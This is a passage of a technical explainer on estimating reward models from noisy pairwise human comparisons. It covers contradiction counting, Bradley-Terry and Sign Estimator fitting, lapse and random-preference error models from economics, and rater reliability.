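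The calculation assumes that raters become less reliable as two options get closer. If they instead chose the worse option 10% of the time no matter how small the gap, the wrong switching point would add about nd contradictions, and d would shrink roughly as 1/n. Counting is therefore slow mainly because the comparisons that determine the answer are also the noisiest.

Chambers and colleagues give a more general bound for classes of preferences that aren't too flexible. The number of comparisons needed is at most proportional to 1/r², where r is the smallest increase in the contradiction rate caused by any preference too far from the truth. In the gamble example, r is proportional to d², so this bound is proportional to 1/d⁴, but the cube-root result shows that about 1/d³ comparisons are enough.

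### Evidence from other opponents

Two options can win equally often against each other even when their comparisons with other options suggest that one is better. Shah and colleagues construct an example with three equally large blocks of items. Any two items from the first two blocks each win half of their comparisons with each other. Items in the first block always beat those in the third, but items in the second block beat them only three-quarters of the time. They rank the first block highest because its items do at least as well as any others against every opponent.

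Minimising contradictions can't recover this order. Moving the whole second block above the first changes only which comparisons between those two blocks count as contradictions, and these comparisons are coin tosses. The ranking with the fewest contradictions will therefore be wrong at least half the time, even when there are many items. Counting wins would separate the blocks, since items in the first win about 67% of all their comparisons and items in the second about 58%.

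The example doesn't contradict the convergence results, because it has exact ties and those results require the better option to win more than half the time. It also can't arise if choice shares depend only on the reward gap, since items with equal rewards would then do equally well against the third block. But it shows how counting can waste information. When two options are next to each other in a ranking, their order depends only on the comparisons between them, no matter how each did against other options. In the running example, with five answers per pair, B wins most of its comparisons with A about 15% of the time. When that happens and A and B each win most of their comparisons with C, counting ranks B above A.

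### The cost of finding the lowest count

Three options have six possible rankings, ten have about 3.6 million, and twenty have about 2.4 quintillion. Some algorithms avoid checking every ranking, but finding the minimum number of contradicted comparisons is NP-hard, so a method guaranteed to solve every case quickly would also give fast solutions to a large family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

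Typical data can be easier to rank than the worst case. Shah and colleagues use an algorithm by Mark Braverman and Elchanan Mossel that very probably finds the best ranking in polynomial time if the better option in every pair wins by at least a fixed margin. The running time then grows no faster than some power of the number of items, but that power is so large that Shah and colleagues left the algorithm out of their simulations. The running time also rises sharply as the margin shrinks.

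Counting causes a related problem for reward models. Developers train them by repeatedly making small changes to the weights to reduce the loss. A small change usually doesn't alter any predicted winner, so the count stays the same and can't be used to choose which way to adjust the weights.

Replacing the count with a convex loss, a smooth bowl-shaped curve without false low points, makes fitting easier but may not produce the ranking with the fewest contradictions. The logistic loss used in Bradley-Terry fitting is one example. In yes-or-no classification, many convex losses lead to the same decisions as counting errors if the model is flexible enough. *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2013) shows that this doesn't carry over to ranking. If minimising a convex loss always produced the ranking with the fewest contradictions, it would solve an NP-hard problem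 quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

Convex losses can fail even when the best ranking is easy to find. Consider these results for three options:

| Pair | Comparisons | Wins for the first option |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 50 | 30 |
| B against C | 50 | 49 |
| A against C | 1,000 | 550 |

The majorities form no cycle and put A above B and B above C. The ranking A, B, C contradicts 471 answers, the fewest of any ranking, while B, A, C contradicts 481. But the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first, with rewards of about 0.93 for B, about 0.25 for A and 0 for C. The 1,000 comparisons between A and C keep A's reward close to C's, and B's 49 wins against C raise B's reward. Together, these results affect the fit more than A's 30 wins to 20 against B.

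The results also meet the low-noise condition that Duchi and colleagues define. A has 100 more wins than losses against C, which is more than the sum of A's lead over B (10) and B's lead over C (48). They prove that every convex loss based on the difference between two scores can fail on data that meet this condition. Requiring a margin between the scores doesn't solve the problem. They recommend combining many people's judgements into a fuller set of preferences before fitting, but this isn't possible when each prompt has only one comparison.

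### Giving some contradictions more weight

Economists use similar counts to measure how inconsistent someone's choices are. The Houtman-Maks index, from 1985, is based on the largest set of choices that a single preference can explain. For comparisons between two options, finding that set is the same problem as applying Kemeny's rule.

For each choice, the swaps index of Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester (2015) counts the available options that the candidate preference ranks above the chosen one. If the preference ranks A first, B second and C third, and a rater sees all three together, choosing B adds one swap and choosing C adds two. The Houtman-Maks index counts either one as a single unexplained choice. When there are only two options, a choice that contradicts the preference adds one swap, so the two indices give the same result.

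Neither index measures the size of a mistake in units of reward, and a plain count doesn't either. In studies of shopping, prices can provide a scale, and Chambers and colleagues describe one method that uses money to measure inconsistency rather than counting mistaken choices. Comparisons of chatbot answers don't come with prices, so they need some other measure of how much better the winner was.

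### Raters who want different things

When raters have different rewards, one possible target is the average reward across the population. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that Bradley-Terry fitting can get the sign of the average reward gap between two responses wrong. Suppose 70% of raters prefer response A to response B by 1, while 30% prefer B by 5. The average gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8, so B is better on average. If every rater follows the logistic rule, A still wins 51.4% of comparisons, so the fit estimates the gap as about +0.06.

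Counting gives the same wrong answer because it also follows the 51.4% majority. If the minority preferred the alternative by 50 instead of 5, the average gap would fall to −14.3, but the response would still win 51.2% of comparisons. Once raters are almost certain of their choice, a stronger preference barely changes their answers. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof that no method can recover the average reward from such comparisons without further assumptions about how raters differ.

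When responses have several features, Bradley-Terry fitting gives some raters more influence than others. Aouad and colleagues derive this assuming that rewards are weighted sums of features and that feature differences follow a bell curve. The fitted feature weights point in the same direction as a weighted average of the raters' own feature weights, where each rater's share depends on how unpredictable their choices are. A rater who chooses almost at random counts for more than one who chooses with near certainty.

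When feature differences follow a bell curve, the formula from Aouad and colleagues implies that raters with the strongest preferences still affect the fit, but that their influence stops growing as their preferences get stronger. Once a rater's preferences are strong, their share falls in inverse proportion to the strength of those preferences, so share times strength levels off instead of falling to zero. Aouad and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the fit ignores these raters in the limit.

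A version of one of their examples shows how this can distort a reward. Half of the raters give correctness a weight of 2 and flattery a weight of −1. The other half give correctness no weight and flattery a weight of 1. On average, correctness has a weight of 1 and flattery 0. But the raters who like flattery have weaker preferences overall, so the fit gives them more influence than the average does, and flattery ends up with about 0.23 times the weight of correctness. If one response is 0.1 less correct than another but 1 more flattering, it gets the higher fitted reward.

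### The Sign Estimator

The Sign Estimator replaces the logistic loss with the count of contradictions, which applies the maximum score method to raters with different rewards. It recovers the order of the average rewards if, for any pair of responses, the raters' reward gaps are symmetric around the average gap.

The proof starts from the case where the average gap is zero. For every rater who prefers the first response by some amount, another prefers the second by the same amount, so each response wins half the time. Increasing the average gap makes every rater more likely to choose the first response, so its share rises above one half. The majority therefore prefers the response with the higher average reward, and counting recovers the order of average rewards.

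The example with correctness and flattery is symmetric. The raters' gaps for the slightly less correct and more flattering response are −1.2 and 1, which average −0.1. It wins 48.1% of comparisons, so counting favours the other response, as the average gap does. The example with the 70% majority isn't symmetric, because a large group has mild preferences and a small group has strong ones. The same would be true of a response that most people like slightly but a few find seriously harmful.

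Aouad and colleagues point out that economists often assume symmetry anyway, since the most common model of varied preferences gives people's weights a bell-shaped distribution. With symmetry, the Sign Estimator recovers the ratios between the average weights if the reward is a weighted sum of features and the comparisons include near ties for every combination of features. They prove that the error then shrinks at roughly the cube-root rate, without the severe slowdown that affects more general methods as the number of features grows.

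In practice, training replaces the abrupt step in the count with a smooth S-shaped curve that gradually gets steeper. Because the curve isn't convex, training can get stuck before it reaches the reward with the lowest count, which is the only one the proof covers. A convex curve would bring back the bias of the standard method.

### A test on simulated raters

Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 interview questions. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a language model, a summary of each person's answers and had it estimate how likely that person was to prefer one response to the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They then fitted 2,880 feature weights to each simulated person, treated these as the true preferences and used them to generate noisy comparisons.

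The error is the angle between the estimated weights and the true average weights, where 0° is a perfect match and 90° means the two are unrelated. With 200,000 comparisons, the error was about 63° for the standard fit and about 41° for the Sign Estimator. The standard fit ranked 11.6% of pairs differently from the true average, compared with 8.2% for the Sign Estimator. The simulated preferences didn't have to be symmetric, so the method may tolerate some departure from its main assumption.

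It is less clear that differences between raters caused most of the original error. When Aouad and colleagues quadrupled the variance of those differences, the standard fit's angle rose only from 63° to 66°. With twelve times the variance, the angle reached 74°, compared with 50° for the Sign Estimator. Some of the improvement in the first test may have come from how the two methods handle noise and 2,880 weights. A language model simulated the raters, and they followed the logistic rule exactly, without any coin tosses.

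They also compared the Sign Estimator with a mixture model, which sorts raters into groups and fits a separate Bradley-Terry reward to each. Unlike the Sign Estimator, the mixture model uses data on which rater gave each answer. Two groups gave better results than the standard fit, but three or five did worse than two, and the Sign Estimator did best overall. The stated design had each rater judge only five pairs, which is very little information for sorting people into groups. The comparison therefore doesn't show how a mixture model would perform with hundreds of answers per rater.

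### Counting preferences as well as contradictions

Instead of estimating an average, researchers can ask how many different preferences lie behind the data. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, chooses the number of preferences k that minimises

k + λ × (the number of choices that none of the k preferences explains).

Each extra preference adds a penalty of 1, so adding one is worthwhile only if it explains at least 1/λ more choices. With a low enough λ, the method keeps a single preference and treats everything else as error, as the Houtman-Maks index does. With λ above 1, it adds preferences until they explain every choice.

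In Liang's example, diners choose from restaurant menus with ten main dishes. When frog legs are also on the menu, they infer that the chef is skilled and tend to choose dishes that are difficult to prepare. Otherwise, they tend to choose simple ones. Explaining every choice would take six preferences, but one explains 47% of choices, two explain 93%, and a third adds only about 3 percentage points. This sharp drop after the second preference suggests that the diners have two real preferences and make some random errors.

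Liang proves that, with enough data, the method finds the correct number of preferences if errors are rare, the preferences lead to sufficiently different choices and λ is in the right range. Errors have to be especially rare when there are many preferences. With more than ten, the error rate can't exceed about 5%. Even when the number is correct, the data may not determine the preferences, because different sets of preferences can explain exactly the same choices.

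The method can't identify groups of raters from pooled comparisons of two options. Any ranking and its reverse together explain every possible answer, since one of them always ranks the chosen option higher. In the running example, the orders A, B, C and C, B, A would explain all the answers, including the coin tosses, even though every rater has the same reward. The method needs choices from menus of three or more options to find more than two preferences or to distinguish a second preference from error.

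## How does structural estimation model human error?

Structural estimation models human error with a formula for the chance of each answer. Economists developed most of these formulas while studying choices between gambles, where people often change their minds when asked again. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites an average consistency of about 75–85% for such choices. If a rater in the running example judged every pair twice, with independent errors, the two answers would match 76% of the time.

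### From a reward to a likelihood

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much different sums of money are worth to someone who chooses between gambles. The researcher first specifies the reward. Chen and Liu use expected utility, the economists' name for expected reward. They leave the shape of the utility curve open, except that more money must be at least as good as less, each extra dollar must add no more utility than the one before, and the curve can't be too steep. They set the utility of no money to 0 and the utility of the largest sum to 1.

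Next comes the error model. Chen and Liu add a Gumbel error with scale s to the expected utility (EU) of each gamble, so the probability of choosing gamble X over gamble Y is

P(X over Y) = 1/(1 + e^(−(EU(X) − EU(Y))/s)).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units. Bradley-Terry fitting sets the noise scale to 1 and lets the rewards take any size, while Chen and Liu fix the range of the utilities and estimate the noise scale s. Estimating s therefore adds no information about a single person, but it becomes informative when s can differ between raters or between comparisons.

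The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of all the recorded choices, and the researcher searches for the utilities and noise scale that maximise it. The search is easy here because, once every utility is divided by s, any local maximum is also a global maximum, and standard software can find it.

Finally, the researcher tests the fit, usually by comparing the model with a richer one that contains it. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the increase in log-likelihood from the simpler model to the richer one. If the richer model has one extra parameter that isn't needed, this statistic will exceed 3.84 in only about 5% of large samples. The Akaike information criterion instead subtracts one from each model's log-likelihood for every parameter, and it can compare models when neither contains the other.

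In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, Hey and Orme (1994) asked 80 people to make 100 choices between pairs of gambles, then repeated the same 100 questions on a second occasion. They fitted models to each person separately, adding normally distributed noise to the difference in value between the two gambles. They compared expected utility with several more general theories, such as ones in which people overweight small probabilities. For many people, several of these theories did not fit clearly better than expected utility. They concluded that expected utility plus noise was a reasonable approximation, and suggested that economists put more effort into understanding the noise.

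A model of error also lets researchers use the pattern of inconsistent answers. Camerer and Harless (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, criticised earlier tests for only counting the answers that agreed with a theory. Suppose a theory implies that anyone who picks the safer gamble in one question will also pick it in another. If 100 people answer both questions, and each answer has a 10% chance of being an error, about 18 people will break the rule, nine in each direction. If all 18 broke it in the same direction, the count would still be 82 consistent people out of 100, but the likelihood under this error model would be much lower, because random errors would very rarely all fall on one side.

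### Noise on the reward gap

The most common error model takes its name from Gustav Fechner, a nineteenth-century psychologist who studied how well people distinguish weights and other sensations. It compares the reward gap with the noise:

P(i over j) = F((r_i − r_j)/s).

F is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the gap is zero. A logistic curve gives the Bradley-Terry model, and a cumulative normal curve gives Thurstone's.

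The Fechner model fails when a small difference is easy to see. A 51% chance of winning $10 is only slightly better than a 50% chance, so the model predicts that people will choose between them almost at random, but nearly everyone notices that the 51% chance is better. The model also predicts that errors disappear as the gap in value grows, but people still make mistakes when the gap is large.

### Ratios of rewards

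The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a model in 1959 in which each option has a positive strength v, and

P(i over j) = v_i/(v_i + v_j).

If v is e^r, this is again the Bradley-Terry model. Some economists instead use the reward raised to the power 1/s as the strength. The error rate then depends on the ratio of the two rewards, so people confuse 100 with 200 as often as they confuse 1 with 2.

This version needs a meaningful zero point, which a sum of money has but a chatbot answer doesn't. With s equal to 1, option A in the running example, worth 4, would beat option B, worth 3, in 57% of comparisons. Adding 100 to both rewards would reduce this to 50.2%, even though the gap between them would be the same. Before that change, option C, worth 0, could never win. The formula also doesn't work for negative rewards.

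### Lapses

If people err only through lapses, which economists also call trembles, and the lapse rate is L, they choose the better option with probability 1 − L/2 on every pair. Camerer and Harless similarly assumed that every choice has the same chance of error.

Maximum likelihood then turns into counting. A ranking that contradicts k of n answers has a likelihood of

(L/2)^k × (1 − L/2)^(n − k),

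which is largest when k is smallest. Choosing the ranking with the fewest contradictions is therefore the best structural estimate for raters who are either fully accurate or not paying attention.

A pure lapse model can't explain why raters make more mistakes on near ties. In the running example, it would predict the same share for all three pairs, but the actual shares range from 70.8% to 93.4%. Researchers therefore usually combine lapses with noise on the gap:

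P(i over j) = (1 − L) × logistic(r_i − r_j) + L/2.

### Recovering the running example

This formula generated the shares in the running example, with L equal to 10%. A researcher who knows the formula but not the rewards or the lapse rate must use the three shares to estimate three numbers: the reward gap between A and B, the reward gap between B and C, and L.

For any candidate lapse rate, the researcher can subtract the random choices from each share and convert the remainder into a gap. The gap between A and C must equal the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, and only one lapse rate meets this condition.

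| Lapse rate tried | A–B gap | B–C gap | Sum of the two | A–C gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.89 | 2.28 | 3.17 | 2.65 |
| 5% | 0.94 | 2.57 | 3.51 | 3.09 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 12% | 1.03 | 3.26 | 4.28 | 4.95 |

The method correctly estimates reward gaps of 1 and 3 and a lapse rate of 10%. The Bradley-Terry fit used the same shares but incorrectly estimated the rewards as 2.92, 2.11 and 0.

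The result depends on the logistic form being right. Replacing the logistic curve with a normal one also reproduces the three shares exactly, but gives a lapse rate of about 11.8% and places B about 74% of the way from C to A instead of 75%. The estimates differ little here because the two curves are similar. But fitting three numbers to three shares leaves no data to test either curve. Adding a fourth option would make a test possible, because there would be six shares and only four numbers to estimate.

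Estimating the lapse rate also takes a lot of data, because most of the information comes from the few mistakes on easy pairs. With 1,000 answers per pair, the standard error is about 3 percentage points for the lapse rate and about 0.5 for the gap between A and C. With 100 answers per pair, the standard error of the lapse rate is about 10 percentage points, as large as the lapse rate itself. Bradley-Terry fitting always places B about 3 percentage points too low on the scale from C to A, but its random error is smaller. According to the usual large-sample approximation, Bradley-Terry fitting gets closer to B's true position on average with fewer than about 500 answers per pair, and structural estimation gets closer with more.

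### A fixed lapse rate in deep reward learning

Paul Christiano and colleagues fixed the lapse rate instead of estimating it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), an influential early demonstration of learning a neural network's reward from comparisons. Raters compared short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The researchers assumed a 10% chance that a rater would answer uniformly at random, because people still make some mistakes no matter how large the reward gap is. They assumed the remaining answers followed the logistic rule, so their model is the one in the running example with L fixed at 10%.

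A fixed lapse rate limits how much one wrong click can affect the reward. With a 10% lapse rate, the model always gives the lower-reward option at least a 5% chance of being chosen, so the loss from one answer never exceeds 3.0. The Bradley-Terry loss has no upper limit.

But a lapse rate that is too high causes a different problem. If raters in the running example never lapsed, A and B would each beat C in more than 95% of comparisons. A model with a 10% lapse rate allows at most 95%, so the fit would keep lowering C's reward without ever reaching a maximum.

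Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen had treated inconsistent choices as random deviations from a true utility function in an earlier AI paper, *Learning a decision maker's utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior* (2004). A wiki page on LessWrong, an online forum, credits them with the first two algorithms that could learn a utility function from inconsistent behaviour. They could only have been the first within AI, since Hey and Orme had fitted models of this kind ten years earlier.

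### When more caution predicts more gambling

Additive noise can have strange effects when the reward depends on a parameter such as risk aversion. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2018) demonstrates this with a choice between $5 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $60 and a 90% chance of $1. It uses a standard formula in which z dollars have utility z^(1−ω)/(1−ω), where a higher ω means greater risk aversion. The gamble has the higher expected utility if ω is below about 0.19.

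A more risk-averse person should be less likely to choose the gamble. With logistic noise of scale 1, the model predicts the following instead.

| Risk aversion (ω) | Chance of choosing the gamble |
|---|---|
| 0 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 22% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 44% |

The chance falls until ω reaches about 0.75, then rises towards one half. Under this formula, high risk aversion shrinks the difference in utility between the two options towards zero while the noise stays the same size, so very cautious people appear to choose almost at random.

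If the noise scale is known, a choice share of 33% could come from someone with an ω of 2 or about 0.32. If a person always takes the $5, the estimate will be 0.75, however cautious that person is. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the problem affects every pair of gambles in which one is riskier than the other, for both standard utility formulas and any independent additive noise. Larger payoffs make it worse by lowering the level of risk aversion at which the chance of choosing the riskier gamble begins to rise.

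They also fitted real choices by 253 people. The model with additive noise estimated an average risk aversion of 0.66, compared with 0.75 for a model without the problem. Among the most risk-averse people, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. Models of how people value delayed payments have the same problem, but it usually appears only at extreme levels of impatience. The two estimates there were almost identical (0.27 and 0.26).

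The objection applies less to the reward models described so far. If a reward is a weighted sum of features, raising the weight on correctness always makes the more correct response more likely to win. The problem arises when one parameter changes both which option is better and the overall size of the gaps in reward between options.

### Preferences that vary between choices

Apesteguia and Ballester recommend putting the randomness in the preference instead of adding it to the utility. In a random preference model, a person's risk aversion varies around an average ω from one choice to the next, and the person always picks the better option according to that moment's preference. If ω* is the level at which the two options are equally good, the chance of choosing the riskier one is

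P(riskier option) = Ψ(ω* − ω),

where Ψ is the cumulative distribution of the variation. This chance always falls as ω rises. For chatbot answers, the equivalent would be a rater whose weights on correctness and brevity shift from one comparison to the next.

The random preference model can't explain why anyone would choose an option that is worse under every possible preference. If one response is both more correct and briefer than another, and the rater values both qualities, the model gives the other response zero probability of being chosen. A single choice of the worse response therefore reduces the likelihood of the whole dataset to zero. Conte and Hey (2018), in *Rehabilitating the Random Utility Model*, had to add a lapse rate to the model for this reason. They also point out that the model becomes hard to compute when several preferences vary at once.

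Conte and Hey replied to Apesteguia and Ballester. They accept that a single pair of gambles can be ambiguous, but argue that a varied set of questions removes the ambiguity. To test this, they treated each model's estimates as the truth and generated 1,000 datasets from each model, using the same questions. They then fitted both models, each with a lapse rate, to every dataset.

| How the simulated choices arose | True average ω | Estimate with additive noise | Estimate with random preferences |
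|---|---|---|---|
| Additive noise | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.696 |
| Random preferences | 0.752 | 0.676 | 0.752 |

Each model gave accurate estimates when it had generated the choices. It also fitted those choices better than the other model did, with an average log-likelihood about 80 higher in one case and 95 higher in the other, so this many choices would be enough to identify which model had generated them. Conte and Hey conclude that additive noise is safe to use. They add that its lower estimate on the real data doesn't prove a bias, because nobody knows the true value and ω has a slightly different meaning in each model. But their simulations partly support the objection, because additive noise underestimates risk aversion by about 10% if preferences do vary.

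### Noise that depends on the context

Nathaniel Wilcox proposed another remedy in 2011, called contextual utility. It assumes that people judge a difference in utility relative to the range of outcomes in front of them:

P(x over y) = F((EU(x) − EU(y)) / (s × (u_best − u_worst))),

where u_best and u_worst are the utilities of the best and worst outcomes that either option could produce. In the choice between $5 and the gamble, those outcomes are $60 and $1. The gamble's advantage as a fraction of this range falls from 0.03 when ω is 0 to −0.18 when ω is 0.75 and −0.90 when ω is 5. The chance of choosing the gamble therefore falls steadily, as it should.

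Apesteguia and Ballester report that contextual utility doesn't solve the problem for gambles with more than three possible outcomes. It also doesn't work for comparisons of two certain options. The range then equals the reward gap, so the gap divided by the range is always 1 and the model predicts the same share for every pair. Applying the idea to chatbot answers would require a wider definition of context, such as all the responses a rater saw to the same prompt.

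A model can also convert each gamble into its certainty equivalent, the certain sum that a person finds equally good, before adding the noise. For the gamble above, the certainty equivalent is $6.90 when ω is 0, $2.80 when ω is 0.5 and $1.11 when ω is 2, while the alternative is always worth $5. If the noise is a random number of dollars, more cautious people choose the gamble less often. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, argue that critics have sometimes demanded a steady relationship in decisions where there is no clear reason to expect one. They propose a weaker condition and show that noise on certainty equivalents meets it under one of the two standard utility formulas, the one in which a person's attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on their wealth.

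In *REDRUM*, Conte and Hey (2026) trace the problem to the noise scale. If high risk aversion shrinks all the utility differences in a dataset by the same factor, a noise scale estimated at the same time shrinks too and cancels the effect. Distortions can appear when the differences shrink by different factors across groups of questions but the model uses one noise scale for all of them. In their simulations, letting the noise scale vary between groups made the estimates stable again.

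### Raters with different noise scales

The noise scale can also vary between people. A simple version of the Bradley-Terry model gives each rater k a reliability b_k, which is the inverse of that rater's noise scale:

P(rater k picks i over j) = 1/(1 + e^(−b_k(r_i − r_j))).

With the rewards from the running example and no lapses, a rater with a reliability of 2 would choose A over B 88% of the time, and a rater with a reliability of 0.5 would choose it 62% of the time. As with a single noise scale, the researcher has to set the unit, here by fixing one rater's reliability or the average across raters.

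When the fit adjusts the reward to match an answer, it multiplies the adjustment by the rater's reliability, so careful raters have more influence. We can also test the model by checking whether the first rater's log-odds are four times the second's on every pair. If the ratio varies from pair to pair, the two raters probably want different things, or at least one of them makes a different kind of error.

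Estimating each rater's reliability separately requires many answers from that rater. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) instead predicts reliability from characteristics such as age, education and experience with chatbots. Reliability is a weighted sum of these characteristics, and the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding. The paper fixes the weight of one characteristic so that reliability and reward have separate units. Reliability can be negative, which means the rater tends to choose the worse response.

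If either the reward or the reliabilities are known, finding the other is a logistic regression with no false peaks. Finding both together is harder because the formula multiplies them. Liu, Lu and Sun therefore alternate between small steps that improve the reward and small steps that improve the reliabilities. They prove that this converges to the truth as the data grow if it starts close enough to the truth and the two sets of estimates don't interact too strongly. In simulations with 200 to 600 comparisons, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true parameters about 95% of the time.

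They then applied the method to PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries scored chatbot responses. They converted the scores from the first exchange of each conversation into 42,306 comparisons. Estimated reliability was 0.283 higher among people aged 55 to 64 than in the baseline age group, and 0.203 higher among people who were somewhat familiar with language models. It was 0.079 lower among people who weren't sure whether they had used one directly. Fluent English made almost no difference (0.009).

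The reported confidence intervals, such as 0.277 to 0.289 for the older group, are probably too narrow, because the method treats all the comparisons as independent even though each person supplied about 28 on average. The estimates also may not measure carefulness. The model assumes that everyone has the same reward, so a group with unusual tastes will appear unreliable even if its members answer carefully.

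Liu, Lu and Sun used their confidence intervals to choose between responses that a language model had generated. Picking the response with the highest lower bound on its reward, instead of the highest estimated reward, led to better scores from a separate reward model in 17 of 20 settings, though the improvements were mostly small. This test shows some benefit from accounting for uncertainty. But both selection rules used the same reward model, so the test doesn't show whether modelling reliability produces a better reward than ordinary Bradley-Terry fitting.

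Other work on the same collection suggests that raters' characteristics only weakly predict how they use the scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, fitted a line for each of 1,394 PRISM raters to convert a reward model's output into that person's scores from 0 to 100. The slope measures how strongly the scores respond to the reward, and the offset measures how generous the rater is overall. Raj checked whether six characteristics, including age, education and English fluency, predicted the slopes or offsets. Only the link between gender and the offset survived a correction for multiple tests, and gender explained just 1.8% of the variation. A rater could use the whole scale and still be inconsistent, so slope isn't the same as reliability. But if age affected reliability as strongly as Liu, Lu and Sun estimate, we might expect some sign of it in the slopes.

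Raj's alternative estimates each rater's line from that person's own scores, then pulls it towards the average. The weight on the personal estimate is τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is the true variation between raters and V is the sampling error in the personal estimate, so a rater with few scores stays close to the average. The typical prediction error was 25.5 points with one line for everyone, 23.7 with a separate line for each rater, and 23.3 with the adjustment. Most of the total improvement came from the offsets, which cancel out when a rater compares two responses, so the benefit for comparisons would probably be smaller. The same adjustment could also be used for each rater's reliability, given enough answers per person.

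### Leaving the noise curve open

Semiparametric estimation avoids choosing between the logistic curve, the normal curve and a curve with lapses. It assumes that

P(i over j) = Ψ(r_i − r_j),

where Ψ can be any curve that never falls as the gap grows. The researcher estimates the curve from the same answers as the reward. This is almost the reverse of Chen and Liu's approach, which fixes the noise curve and leaves the utility curve mostly open.

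In one procedure, from the economist Stephen Cosslett in 1983, the researcher sorts the comparisons by the gap a candidate reward predicts, finds the rising curve that best fits the answers, and records the likelihood. The researcher repeats this for other candidates and keeps the one with the highest likelihood. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, adapts the procedure to language models. He notes that the likelihood can change abruptly between similar candidates, which makes the best one hard to find. He therefore also adapts Roger Klein and Richard Spady's 1993 method, which estimates the curve by averaging the answers to comparisons with similar predicted gaps. He adjusts it so that small errors in the curve affect the result much less.

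If the shape of the curve is left open, the estimate depends more on the comparisons. In the running example, the three shares show only that the gap between B and C is larger than the gap between A and B. B could be anywhere from just over halfway between C and A to almost level with A, because some rising curve would fit each position. Assuming a logistic curve with lapses narrowed this range to a single position, 75% of the way from C to A.

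More responses can provide the missing information. Suppose raters also judge a response D, and B beats D exactly as often as D beats C. Then the reward gap between B and D must equal the gap between D and C, whatever the shape of the curve. With enough responses at different levels of reward, the researcher can divide the whole scale into equal steps. Kallus proves that the ratios between gaps are identified when the responses to a prompt are varied enough, but the unit is still not identified.

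Kallus avoids the need for a unit of reward by changing the last step of RLHF. He limits how far the model can move from the starting model and maximizes average reward within that limit, instead of fixing the strength of a penalty for moving away. Doubling every reward then does not change which model is best. His methods learn the language model directly, without first fitting a separate reward model.

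A semiparametric model can account for random answers without estimating a lapse rate if raters answer at random equally often on every pair, because random answers then only flatten the curve relating reward gap to choice probability. But the model still assumes that one curve applies to every rater and every comparison. If raters answer at random more often when a response is very long, two pairs with the same reward gap can have different shares of raters choosing the higher-reward response, and no single curve will fit both.

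## Can choices alone tell a small reward gap from a careless judgement?

Researchers can't tell a small reward gap from a careless judgement by choices alone unless they assume something about raters' attention. If only 55% of raters prefer one answer to another, the answers may be almost equally good, or one may be much better for a reason that most raters missed. Asking more raters makes the estimate of 55% more precise but doesn't rule out either explanation.

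### One set of shares, two sets of rewards

Choice shares identify only the reward gap divided by the noise scale, as Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser note in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). A gap of 1 with a noise scale of 1 gives the same 73.1% share for the higher-reward option as a gap of 3 with a noise scale of 3.

A shared noise scale affects only the unit of reward, but the problem is more serious if the noise differs between pairs. The table below gives two explanations for the shares in the running example without coin tosses.

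| Pair | Choice share | Rewards 4, 3, 0: gap and noise scale | Rewards 2, 1, 0: gap and noise scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73.1% | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| B over C | 95.3% | 3 and 1 | 1 and 1/3 |
| A over C | 98.2% | 4 and 1 | 2 and 1/2 |

Both explanations predict exactly the same answers, but they rank gambles differently. If the rewards for A, B and C are 4, 3 and 0, B is better than a gamble with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C, because the gamble's expected reward is only 2.4. If the rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the gamble is better, because its expected reward is 1.2 and B's is 1.

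The same problem affects comparisons of reward gaps across prompts if each prompt has its own noise scale, as in Khorasani and colleagues' model. A 73% preference on a confusing prompt could reflect a much larger gap than a 73% preference on a simple one.

### Attention and defaults

Xing describes each comparison with the formula

log-odds = default + attention × reward gap.

The reward is the value the rater would assign after taking in all the relevant information. Attention, which is zero or positive, is the inverse of the noise scale. The default is anything that favours one option regardless of the reward gap, such as its position on the screen or a familiar format. With no default, the higher-reward option is chosen 55.0% of the time whether the gap is 4 and attention is 0.05, or the gap is 0.2 and attention is 1.

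The motivation comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people decide how much information to gather and treat information as costly. For each pair, the rater chooses a decision rule that maximises

expected payoff − κ × information,

where κ is the price of information. The amount of information is the mutual information between the evidence and the choice, which measures how much the evidence helps to predict the choice. Under the best rule, the probability of choosing an option, given the evidence, is proportional to

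(how often the rater chooses that option overall) × e^(payoff/κ).

We get Xing's formula by dividing this expression for one option by the same expression for the other and taking the logarithm. The overall tendency to choose each option becomes the default, and attention equals 1/κ. If checking a pair takes twice as much effort per unit of information, attention halves.

This derivation applies when the evidence is fixed and the rater sometimes chooses each option. Xing assumes the formula for observed choice shares, which the theory motivates but does not prove. In practice, "attention" also reflects other sources of error. In the running example, the coin tosses produce an apparent attention of 0.89 on A against B, 0.76 on B against C and 0.66 on A against C, even though the true lapse rate is the same on every pair.

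### The cycle-sum test

The cycle-sum test checks whether the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle. Differences in reward always do, so rewards can reproduce the shares exactly only if the log-odds also add up to zero.

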